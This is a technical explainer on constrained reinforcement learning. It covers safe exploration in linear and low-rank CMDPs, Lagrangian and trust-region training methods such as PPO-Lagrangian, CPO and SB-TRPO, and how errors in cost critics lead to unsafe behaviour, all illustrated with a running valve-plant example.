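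Before each episode, the agent estimates the reward and cost of candidate policies from past data, then adds an allowance for uncertainty to both. This makes the reward estimates optimistic, which draws the agent towards actions it knows little about, and the cost estimates pessimistic. If the cost limit is 25, the agent rejects a policy with an estimated cost of 22 and an allowance of 5, because the true cost could be 27. It accepts one with an estimated cost of 19 and an allowance of 4.

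The candidates differ in a weight λ on safety. At λ = 0, the policy pursues reward alone, and a larger λ makes it more cautious. The agent chooses as follows:

1. It tests the most cautious candidate. If even that one fails the pessimistic test, it runs the known safe policy for this episode and collects more data.
2. Otherwise it tests λ = 0, and runs that policy if it passes.
3. If λ = 0 fails, it searches by bisection. It tests the λ halfway between one that failed and one that passed, replaces the matching endpoint, and repeats. It then runs the policy for the smallest λ that passed.

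Bisection makes sense because safety improves steadily with λ when the estimates are exact. This may not hold when the estimates come from data, so the search can miss the best λ. The policy it returns has still always passed the test. The number of halvings is roughly proportional to H. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs needed computation of order K^H.

The agent can't stay with the safe policy forever, because each run reduces its uncertainty about that policy. Once the uncertainty is small compared with ξ, the most cautious candidate passes. Kitamura and colleagues show that this takes at most about d³H⁴/ξ² episodes, times a logarithmic factor. For a linear MDP with 21 features, 100 steps and a margin of 10, that is about 9.3 billion episodes before the logarithmic factor. If the safe policy keeps all the valves closed, the plant could in principle deliver nothing during those episodes.

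The regret bound has three parts, again leaving out logarithmic factors:

H² √(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + (H⁴/ξ) √(d⁵K).

The first part matches a standard algorithm with no constraint, and the second comes from running the safe policy. The third comes from pessimism and is larger than the first by a factor of dH²/ξ, which is 21,000 in this example. It is unclear how much of that is necessary. In small simulated problems, the algorithm stayed within the limit throughout while its average regret fell, whereas the earlier linear algorithm exceeded the limit.

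"Zero violation" here still refers to expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. The proof also covers only one constraint and a fixed starting state, and assumes the agent already knows the reward and cost of each action, although the paper describes that last assumption as easy to relax.

### What it costs to learn the features

All the results so far require the features to be given in advance. A low-rank CMDP has the same form as a linear CMDP, P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′), but the agent must also learn φ. Zhou and colleagues give the first guarantees on regret and constraint violation for this case.

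The REP-PD-TEG algorithm fits the features by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the observed transitions most probable. It then plans with an optimistic estimate of reward and cost, and raises the weight on safety when estimated cost exceeds the limit. Features fitted only to the current policy's actions could be badly wrong about other actions, so the agent collects data in round k by acting at random with probability ε_k = k^(−p) and following its latest policy otherwise.

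The choice of p involves a trade-off. Less random action means worse features, so the regret and soft violation of the learned policies grow as K^(1/2 + p). The random actions themselves add a loss that grows as K^(1 − p). There are two natural choices:

- With p = 0, every data-gathering action is random. The learned policies then achieve the √K rate, but this leaves out the harm that the random actions do.
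- With p = 1/4, the two exponents are equal, and both regret and soft violation grow as K^(3/4) with the random actions included.

A second algorithm, REP-PD-H-TEG, addresses hard violation by testing candidate policies against a pessimistic estimate, much as OPSE-LCMDP does. Its regret grows faster, as K^(3/4 + p), so the balance is at p = 1/8. Both regret and hard violation then grow as K^(7/8) when exploratory actions are included. Halving the average loss takes 4 times as many rounds at the √K rate, 16 times as many at K^(3/4) and 256 times as many at K^(7/8).

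With p = 1/8, the agent still acts at random on 18% of steps after a million rounds. In the large version of the plant, a random action is a random valve setting. If each open valve adds one unit of pressure and the limit is 12 units, about 13% of all settings exceed the limit. A 100-step episode would then contain about two over-pressure steps from exploration alone. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode during learning. If no candidate passes the hard test, REP-PD-H-TEG still runs the last one because it has no safe policy to return to.

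Their bounds also grow in proportion to the number of actions, because random exploration has to cover them all. This factor is 21 in the small plant and a million in the large version. Learning features in this way removes only the dependence on the number of states.

### How much the assumptions demand

Realisability means that the approximator can represent the true function. Zhou and colleagues assume that the true transition model is on a finite list of candidates and that the agent always finds the best fit exactly, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a neural network in practice.

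The plant's 0-or-1 cost shows how easily realisability fails. The cost is 0 with up to 12 valves open and 1 with 13 or more, and no weighted sum of the valve settings reproduces that jump. An engineer could add a feature that marks excess pressure, but would have to know the danger in advance. Limiting the pressure itself, which is linear in the valve settings, is easier.

When the features cannot fit the Q-function exactly, the error in the estimated Q-function can exceed the misfit. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds this error by the misfit times (1 + a coverage factor), plus a term for imperfect optimisation. The coverage factor is large when the agent fits its weights on a narrow set of situations and then applies them far outside that set, for example when it fits on settings with few open valves and predicts for settings with many.

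Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, carry such an error through to safety. Most earlier guarantees concern an average over training, but theirs covers the single policy that comes out at the end. Both its lost reward and its violation include a term of order

H^(5/3) ε_act^(1/3) / ξ^(1/3),

where ε_act measures how far the policy model falls short of the ideal update, and ξ is again a safety margin. More data doesn't shrink this term. With H = 100 and ξ = 10 it equals 1,000 × ε_act^(1/3), so keeping it below 10 requires an ε_act of at most one millionth. This is an upper limit on the damage, and the actual violation may be far smaller, but the theorem gives little reassurance to someone whose model is only roughly right.

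This margin plays the same role as the Slater constant in the tabular bounds, and the assumption that some policy has one is called Slater's condition. Tran and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues assume that such a policy exists, while Kitamura and colleagues assume that the agent has one from the start. As before, a limit of zero over-pressure steps leaves no margin, so none of the three guarantees applies.

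Limiting the cost of each step can avoid this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) requires the cost of every action to stay below a threshold. If the cost is pressure, the agent is never allowed to exceed the threshold, but keeping all valves closed leaves a margin of 12 units. The agent starts with a known safe action in each state and adds others once their worst plausible cost is below the threshold.

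Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues later found an error in the proof of the regret bound (*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, 2025). The proof treated the set of available actions as fixed, but the agent estimates that set from data, and a slight change in the estimate can add or remove a valuable action. They repaired the proof for feature spaces in which a straight line from the safe action to any other available action passes only through available actions. They also gave a new algorithm for some spaces without this property, provided the agent can make small changes in every direction around the safe action.

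On/off valves satisfy neither condition, because no action lies between open and closed. Valves that can open partway would satisfy the first, since the agent could move gradually from closed towards any other setting. The regret bound would still require the plant to be a linear MDP.

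## How is a safety constraint trained into a neural network policy?

Most engineers who train agents for large problems use ordinary neural networks, which none of the guarantees for linear models cover. They usually multiply the cost by a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. They adjust λ during training until the policy's expected total cost meets the limit d. In this section, a violation is the amount by which that cost exceeds d.

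### The policy and its two critics

A typical agent has three networks. The policy network takes the state and returns a probability for each action. The reward critic estimates V_R(s), the expected future reward from state s under the current policy. The cost critic estimates V_C(s), the expected future cost.

The critics help to work out the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

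A_R(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − V_R(s) and A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s).

A positive A_C means that the action leads to more cost than usual. The agent needs the critics only during training. Afterwards, the policy network chooses actions without any check on them.

### From a limit to a price

The CMDP asks for the largest J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. The Lagrangian combines the two into one expression:

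L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ], with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to J_R(π). Maximising L against this opponent therefore has the same solution as the CMDP.

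Training algorithms reverse the order of optimisation and look for the λ that minimises the largest L any policy can reach. This is the dual problem. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc.

In the earlier example, bold operation has reward 100 and cost 40, cautious operation has reward 60 and cost 10, and the cost limit is 25. Bold operation scores 100 − 15λ and cautious operation scores 60 + 15λ. The higher of the two scores is lowest at λ = 4/3, where both equal 80. The best policy that meets the limit is an even mixture of the two modes of operation, and its reward is also 80.

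### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each round can change the policy. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records every state, action, reward and cost. The average total cost is its estimate of J_C.
2. It estimates both advantages for each recorded step by comparing what followed with what the critics predicted. If the cost critic predicted 3 over-pressure steps and 5 followed after the agent opened valve 7, the estimate of A_C is 2. Suppose that A_R is 3.
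3. It combines them into A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is 0.5. With λ = 2, it is −0.33.
4. It changes the policy network's weights to make actions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. PPO gives no credit for moving an action's probability beyond a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value.
5. It fits both critics to the new data.
6. It raises λ if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

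The division by 1 + λ comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) and prevents a large λ from changing the policy too much. Their version updates λ before the policy instead of after it. It also keeps the two critics separate, because λ may change quickly and a single critic for r − λc would then be out of date.

### How λ lags behind the cost

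The standard rule for λ is gradient ascent on the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d)).

Apart from the floor at zero, λ is thus a running sum of past violations. Engineers call this integral control, and it is prone to oscillation. Stooke and colleagues replace it with a PID rule, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard industrial controller:

I ← max(0, I + J_C − d)

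λ = max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − previous J_C)).

The proportional term responds to the current violation, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost even when it is below the limit. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to gradient ascent.

Suppose the average costs in three successive rounds are 45, 35 and 25, the limit is 25, and λ starts at 0. The table uses α = K_I = 0.05, K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0.

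| Round | Average cost | λ after the gradient update | λ after the PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under the gradient rule, λ is lowest when the violation is worst and peaks just as the violation ends. If a steady λ of 1 would hold the cost at 25, λ is now 50% too high, so the policy becomes more cautious than necessary. λ starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit, and it keeps falling until the cost exceeds the limit again. The PID rule reacts strongly at once and eases off as the cost comes down. In real training, it would also bring the cost down sooner, so the sum I would grow less.

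Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. With the gradient rule, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping reward high. A larger α also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The benefit of the proportional term may depend on the task, since *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and gradient updates on its tasks, even after considerable tuning.

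*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative based on another industrial technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Its rule compares the cost with a moving target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit. At one of the speeds tested in the paper, a target starting at 45 would be 39.7 after 10 units of training time and 25.8 after 50. The rule also estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than λ and offsets that drift.

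On a task where a simulated racing car drives to a goal, PPO exceeded its cost limit during 81% of training with the gradient rule, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. The results varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points. With TD3, a different learning algorithm, the figures were 75%, 73% and 71%, so ADRC's advantage almost disappeared. Even 47% would be unacceptable for training on a real plant.

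### What zero duality gap leaves open

In the valve example, the dual problem and the original both gave 80. The difference between the two answers is called the duality gap, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it is zero for a general class of policies. As *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the problem is not convex in the policy, and nonconvex problems often have a gap. But the problem is convex in the occupancies from the linear programme, because reward and cost are both linear in them and the possible occupancies form a convex set.

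A finite network may not be able to represent all those policies. Suppose a network could represent bold and cautious operation but no mixture of them. The best policy within the limit would earn 60, while the dual problem's value would still be 80. For sufficiently rich networks, the 2019 proof shows only that the gap is approximately zero, and the paper adds that a zero gap does not mean one can always solve the problem.

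Even with an ideal network, the right λ does not identify a safe policy. At λ = 4/3, bold operation, cautious operation and every mixture of them score 80, so an algorithm that maximises L could return the bold policy, which has a cost of 40. Bold operation scores higher than cautious operation when λ is slightly below 4/3, and lower when λ is slightly above it. Training may therefore switch back and forth between the two, as in the earlier example of soft violation, and the policy the operator gets depends on when training stops.

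Finding the best policy for a given λ is a reinforcement learning problem, which PPO-Lagrangian only partly solves before changing λ again. Yu and colleagues note that existing theory guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, where no small change to the network's weights brings a first-order improvement. The policy at such a point may be far from the best one.

The theorem also assumes a single transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy must meet the limit in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. An operator who knew only that valves stick between 1% and 5% of the time could face the same problem.

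### Building the limit into every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep the policy within the limit throughout training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the running λ with a small constrained problem in each round. Starting from the current policy π_k, the algorithm looks for a policy π that solves:

maximise E[ A_R(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

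and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved, and the policies within δ of the current policy form the trust region. The expectations use the new policy's actions but the states that the current policy visits. This is a good approximation when the two policies are similar, because they then visit similar states.

The problem is still too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of weights. CPO therefore approximates reward and cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic. With Δθ as the change in the weights, the problem becomes:

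maximise g · Δθ subject to c + b · Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. The solution also has a multiplier, but CPO recomputes it in each round, so past violations don't accumulate in it. CPO then shortens the step until it satisfies the constraints, as estimated from the recorded data.

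Suppose that one step within the trust region can lower the predicted cost by at most 7. If the cost is 30 and the limit is 25, CPO can return to the limit and use the rest of the step to gain reward. If the cost is 45, no permitted step is enough. CPO then takes a recovery step, the full step in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

Δθ = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b.

This step does not account for reward. In the same situation, Yu and colleagues choose the step that exceeds the limit by the least. They average their approximations over many rounds of data and prove that their method converges to a stationary point of the constrained problem.

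CPO's guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the second term is 140. In the valve plant, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. The proof also assumes that the algorithm solves the trust-region problem exactly, whereas the practical version relies on approximations, sampled data and an imperfect critic.

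To allow for such errors, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a safety margin based on the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. In their tests on simulated robots, CPO held this stricter cost close to the limit in most tasks. The running-λ method they compared it with was less steady. For example, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, and its cost then spiked before λ had risen enough to prevent it. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO.

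### Training for zero cost

A cost limit of zero causes problems for both approaches. Cost is never negative, so J_C − 0 is never negative, and the gradient rule can only raise λ. If λ starts too low, the agent may remain unsafe for a long time, and if λ becomes too high, it can never come down.

CPO may spend most of its time on recovery steps. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example of the harm this does. The agent can enter a second state, where one action is unsafe and another is safe and earns a reward. The best policy always enters this state and takes the safe action. At first, however, the agent sometimes takes the unsafe action, so entering more often would increase the expected cost. The recovery step therefore never makes entering more likely. An agent that starts by entering 30% of the time would never earn more than 30% of the available reward.

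Their algorithm, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks each update for only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. It calculates one step that is best for reward, Δ_r, and another that is best for cost, Δ_c. It then blends them:

Δ = (1 − μ) Δ_r + μ Δ_c,

with the smallest μ that achieves the required reduction. Suppose that Δ_r would raise the cost by 4, Δ_c would lower it by 8, and β = 0.75. The update must then lower the cost by 6, which gives μ = (4 + 6) / (4 + 8) = 0.83. With β = 1, the idealised update behaves like CPO.

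In a finite MDP, the idealised update with β below 1 converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. The practical version has only a local guarantee, which assumes exact gradients. Its main variant uses no critics and calculates advantages directly from the recorded episodes, which cuts computing time by more than a factor of ten.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and set every other method's cost limit to zero. The table shows some results for a task in which a simple robot moves to goals among many hazards. "Safe reward" is the average reward when the reward for any episode with a cost is counted as zero.

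| Method | Episodes with no cost | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| PPO with PID updates | 81% | −1.8 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |

CPO was safer than SB-TRPO but failed at the task. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward, though about a third of its episodes included an unsafe event. Wagner and colleagues assume training takes place in simulation and recommend further safeguards when the policy is in use.

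### A separate price for each state

A single λ gives cost the same weight in every state, and training adjusts it based only on the average cost. Suppose the limit is 25, and the plant starts half of its episodes in a state with an expected cost of 0 and the other half in a state with an expected cost of 50. The average equals the limit, so λ doesn't change, even though the second state's expected cost is twice the limit. Raising λ would make the agent more cautious in both states, including the one that is already safe.

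A limit for every state, V_C(s) ≤ d, needs a multiplier λ(s) for every state, which is a million for the valve plant and infinitely many for a robot with continuous sensor readings. Researchers therefore train a fourth network that takes the state s and returns λ(s). The simplest method adjusts this network by gradient ascent, so that λ(s) rises where V_C(s) exceeds d and falls elsewhere.

Using a neural network to give each state its own Lagrange multiplier, λ(s), tends to make the oscillations worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) attributes this to generalisation. When λ(s) overshoots in one state, it also rises in similar states that may be safe. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, later updates can erase the high multiplier there, even though the state is still dangerous.

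Their method, ALaM, first calculates a target for each sampled state,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the excess of predicted cost over the limit. It then fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression. It also adds a penalty proportional to ρF(s)² to the policy's objective, which takes effect before the multiplier network has changed. If λ(s) = 1, ρ = 2 and F(s) = 0.4, the target is 1.8, and the penalty means that the current policy update already uses a price of 1.8.

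In eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, ALaM oscillated less than a plain multiplier network and had the best overall balance of reward and cost. Replacing the regression with gradient ascent increased the oscillations. The convergence proof assumes that the networks fit their targets exactly, that reward is concave in the policy and that cost is convex in it. Neural network policies don't generally meet these conditions. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar quadratic penalty with a single λ, because inaccurate cost estimates early in training made λ swing.

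A limit for each state constrains only expected cost, as the CMDP's single limit does. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* reports that a Lagrangian method had an average cost of 16.7, but a cost of at least 51 in the worst tenth of episodes.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, address this by applying λ only to the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. If half the episodes cost 0 and half cost 50, the average cost meets a budget of 25, but the average excess is 12.5, so λ rises. The agent also tracks the remaining budget, as in the earlier plant example. The policy and λ both depend on the budget, so the operator can change it after training. The method outperformed all the alternatives on 16 navigation tasks and matched or outperformed them on six tasks with speed limits.

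### Continuous robots and on/off valves

All the experiments in this section used continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, but the valve plant's actions are discrete. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and SB-TRPO need only the probability of the action the agent took and the gradient of that probability, so they also work with 21 discrete actions. ALaM and Moghimi and Ávila Pires's method build on soft actor-critic, which improves the policy by calculating how a critic's estimate changes when the action changes slightly, and a valve that is either open or closed can't change slightly. With 21 actions, the agent can instead average the critic's estimates over all of them, but in the large version of the plant this would take over a million estimates for every state in every update.

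## How do approximation errors become unsafe behaviour, and how would one notice?

The training methods described so far use a cost critic to identify actions the agent should avoid. If the critic underestimates costs, the agent can exceed its cost limit while the critic predicts that it is safe. This can happen when the critic fails to distinguish similar states, its updates amplify each other's errors, the agent learns to favour actions whose costs the critic underestimates most, or the agent reaches states that were not in the critic's training data.

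In this section, a violation is an unsafe event, such as a step with too much pressure, and d is the number of features.

### Similar features, different danger

Suppose the plant is safe with valves 1 to 7 open, so its future cost is 0. Valve 20 leads into a cracked section of pipe, and opening it too raises the future cost to 10. The cost critic uses the 21 linear features described earlier, and all its weights start at zero. Both settings activate the same eight features, and opening valve 20 activates a ninth.

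The agent now has one accident with valve 20 open. With α = 0.0125, each of the nine active weights rises by 0.0125 × 10 = 0.125. The predicted cost of the dangerous setting rises to 1.125, and that of the safe setting rises to 1. The agent then returns to the safe setting many times and observes no cost, which pushes the eight shared weights back to zero. These safe visits reduce the predicted cost of the dangerous setting to 0.125, one-ninth of its value just after the accident.

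Valve 20 has its own weight, so the critic would eventually learn the difference. But if the same pattern repeats, the prediction takes about 55 accidents to reach half the true cost.

The problem is worse when the features don't distinguish the two settings, which is called feature aliasing. Suppose the critic's only input is the number of open valves, as in the simplified table described earlier, and valve 20 is open in 1% of visits to settings with eight open valves. The best single prediction for all of these settings is then 0.1, and more data will not improve it. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists this confusion between states among the problems that function approximation can cause.

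The remedy is to add features that separate safe settings from dangerous ones, but the engineer may not know which features are needed. If the danger comes from two valves being open together, a feature for every pair adds 190 to the original 21, and a feature for every group of three adds another 1,140. A neural network can learn such features itself, but only if its training data include the accidents that reveal them.

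### When errors amplify each other

Combining function approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy learning can make estimates grow without limit. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad" in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Bootstrapping means updating one estimate from another, as Q-learning does when it uses its own estimate for the next state. Off-policy learning means evaluating one policy with data from another, such as last month's operating records.

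*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads to itself. Neither state incurs a cost, so the true future cost is 0 in both. The critic has a single weight w and predicts a future cost of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, so it would be exactly right with w = 0.

With γ = 0.99, the target for either state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. The two updates change w by

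α (1.98w − w) = 0.98αw in state 1, and

2α (1.98w − 2w) = −0.04αw in state 2.

With α = 0.1, an update in state 1 moves w 9.8% further from zero, and an update in state 2 moves it 0.4% back toward zero. If the data contain both states equally often, w is about 7,700 times its original size after 100 updates in each. If w started slightly above zero, the critic predicts a very large cost. If w started slightly below zero, the predicted cost keeps falling, so both states look increasingly safe.

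Removing any one of the three ingredients fixes this example. In a table, both estimates would shrink to zero. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the measured cost of 0. With data from the policy itself, a 100-step episode would contain one update in state 1 and 99 in state 2, and w would shrink by about a quarter per episode. As *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, how often each state occurs affects the stability of an approximator but not of a table.

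Leemon Baird published a similar six-state example in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that any two of the ingredients are safe together. That may be too optimistic, since *Learning to Play* cites a case where training diverged even with on-policy data.

Deep Q-networks, which use neural networks for Q-learning, combine all three ingredients. Bista attributes their success to two additions that made training stable enough in practice. Experience replay trains the network on steps drawn from a store of past experience. The second addition, a target network, is a copy of the network that the agent uses to calculate targets and keeps fixed for a while before replacing it. This makes the targets steadier, but also out of date, which slows learning.

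A target network alone would not stabilise the two-state example. If the agent fits w fully to the fixed targets, weighting both states equally, w still grows by 18.8% each time the target network is updated. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a linear version of Q-learning that uses a target network, truncates the estimates, and is provably stable, up to an approximation error.

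That error can be large. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the true future cost must lie between 0 and 100, so an engineer can truncate predictions to that range. In the two-state example, truncation corrects a negative w immediately, but a positive w grows until it settles at 59.4. Learning is then stable, but the agent is far too cautious because the critic predicts a cost of 59.4 in one harmless state and 100 in the other.

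Baird instead proposed changing the weights to reduce the squared gap between each estimate and its target, while accounting for how the weights also change the target. This method always converges, but generally to a different answer.

The agent can also avoid off-policy data, but it then needs more experience. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, compared both approaches in a driving simulator, training each agent once for 512,000 steps. At an intersection without traffic lights, on-policy PPO with PID updates had 4,969 unsafe events during training and 183 collisions in 2,000 test episodes. Their off-policy method, COX-Q, had 1,123 unsafe events and 12 collisions. However, Cheng and colleagues argue that off-policy learning makes cost estimates more biased and noisier, which worsens the swings in λ described earlier.

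### How choosing the safest-looking action selects errors

Suppose every action has a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 2. An agent that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost is likely to pick one whose cost the critic underestimates. With 21 actions, the expected error of the lowest prediction is about −1.9σ, so the chosen action's predicted cost averages about 6.2. With 2^20 actions, the expected error is about −4.9σ, and the predicted cost averages close to zero, although the true cost is still 10.

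A real network's errors are not independent, because it uses shared parameters to predict the costs of similar valve settings. True costs also differ between actions, so fewer actions are likely to have the lowest prediction. Both facts usually make the bias smaller than these figures suggest, but they don't remove it.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that gradual policy updates also favour actions with underestimated costs. They found that, for both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, the critics' predictions during training were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Bootstrapping then carries the error to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 0.1 in the next state's value, repeated at every update, can build up to 9.9.

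*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a cost critic matter more than errors in a reward critic. A reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, but a cost critic also has to estimate the size of the cost accurately, because the agent compares that estimate with a limit.

One remedy is to train several critics, called an ensemble, and average their predictions, as Cheng and colleagues do. If the critics' errors are independent, averaging four critics halves σ and therefore the selection bias, but it takes more computation than using one.

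A more cautious cost estimate is the ensemble's average plus k times its standard deviation, as in *Don't Trade Off Safety*. Suppose the critics predict a cost of 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the limit is 9. With k = 1, the agent treats the cost as 9.5 and rejects the action. This guards against underestimates, but it also rules out some safe policies.

Li and colleagues train each critic to predict a range of possible costs, pool the predictions and discard the lowest. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, discarding too many could slow learning, so they kept all the predictions and used an average of the high ones. The critics still underestimated cost early in training, and the robots exceeded their cost limit. Li and colleagues concluded that this underestimation was a bigger obstacle in these tasks than how the robots explored.

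Adding the same amount of pessimism everywhere may not help. Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them, adjusting its size according to the critic's measured bias. This reduced violations and kept reward similar to that of other methods. When they replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. Their method requires that the agent first have some accidents or be given records of some.

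### States the critic has never seen

A critic learns from the states that past policies visited, but the agent uses it to choose a new policy, which may visit others. Suppose the plant has never had more than 10 valves open and the pressure limit is 12 units. Every recorded cost is zero, so a critic that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. Opening more valves delivers more product, so the next policy may open 13. This change in the states and actions the critic must evaluate is called distribution shift.

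Approximation error can make the action rated safest a poor choice. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pour almonds into a pan, using 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step the robot generated 50 possible actions, and a critic ranked them by safety. Higher-ranked actions generally gave better results, but the top-ranked action did worse than the 10th. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar actions, which are more common at the top of the ranking. They ran only 20 trials for each setting, so the best rank is uncertain, and an engineer would have to find it again for another robot.

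Ensembles can help here because critics often disagree about unfamiliar states, but they may also all make the same mistake. In the plant example, every critic has seen only zero costs, so all of them may predict zero for 13 open valves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pooling the critics' predictions, as their method does, makes the critics learn in similar ways, which may hide their uncertainty about unfamiliar states.

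Keeping the policy close to the data avoids relying on such predictions. CPO's trust region does this but slows learning. When the agent has only a fixed set of records, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic to predict a high cost for unfamiliar actions as well as for known unsafe ones. In the plant, this would stop the agent from opening 13 valves, but could also stop it from opening 11 or 12, which is safe and delivers more product.

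### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Better features would reduce all these errors. In the ideal case, called linear realisability, the optimal Q-function is exactly a weighted sum of d known features. Even then, finding a good policy can take an exponential amount of data.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that even when the optimal action-value function is linear in d features, and the learner can start a simulator from any state with any action, the number of simulated steps it needs in the worst case is exponential in d or in the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number. The proof relies on the fact that a d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles. Each action gets one of these directions, and one action is secretly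 the best. Trying the others reveals almost nothing about which one it is.

The proof assumes exponentially many actions and noisy rewards at the end of each episode. The large version of the plant has a million actions, but their features overlap heavily, so it doesn't closely resemble this worst case. If transitions and rewards are both deterministic, learning no longer has to take an exponential amount of data.

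Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, show that the problem can remain exponentially hard with far fewer actions, about the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2), where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. They also give an algorithm that is efficient for a small, fixed number of actions, under additional conditions such as deterministic transitions. It needs an amount of data polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where A is the number of actions and δ is the tolerated loss of reward. With 21 features, 21 actions, 100 steps and δ = 10, (dH/δ)^A is more than 10^48.

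The same paper shows that an engineer can't, in general, avoid the large number of actions by having the agent set one valve at a time. This turns one choice among about a million into 20 choices between two options, but the half-finished settings become new states, and the original features may not describe them.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that having a best action in every state that beats the rest by a clear margin makes the problem easier only with a simulator. An agent that has to learn by running each episode from the start, as in a real plant, may still need exponentially many episodes, again assuming exponentially many actions.

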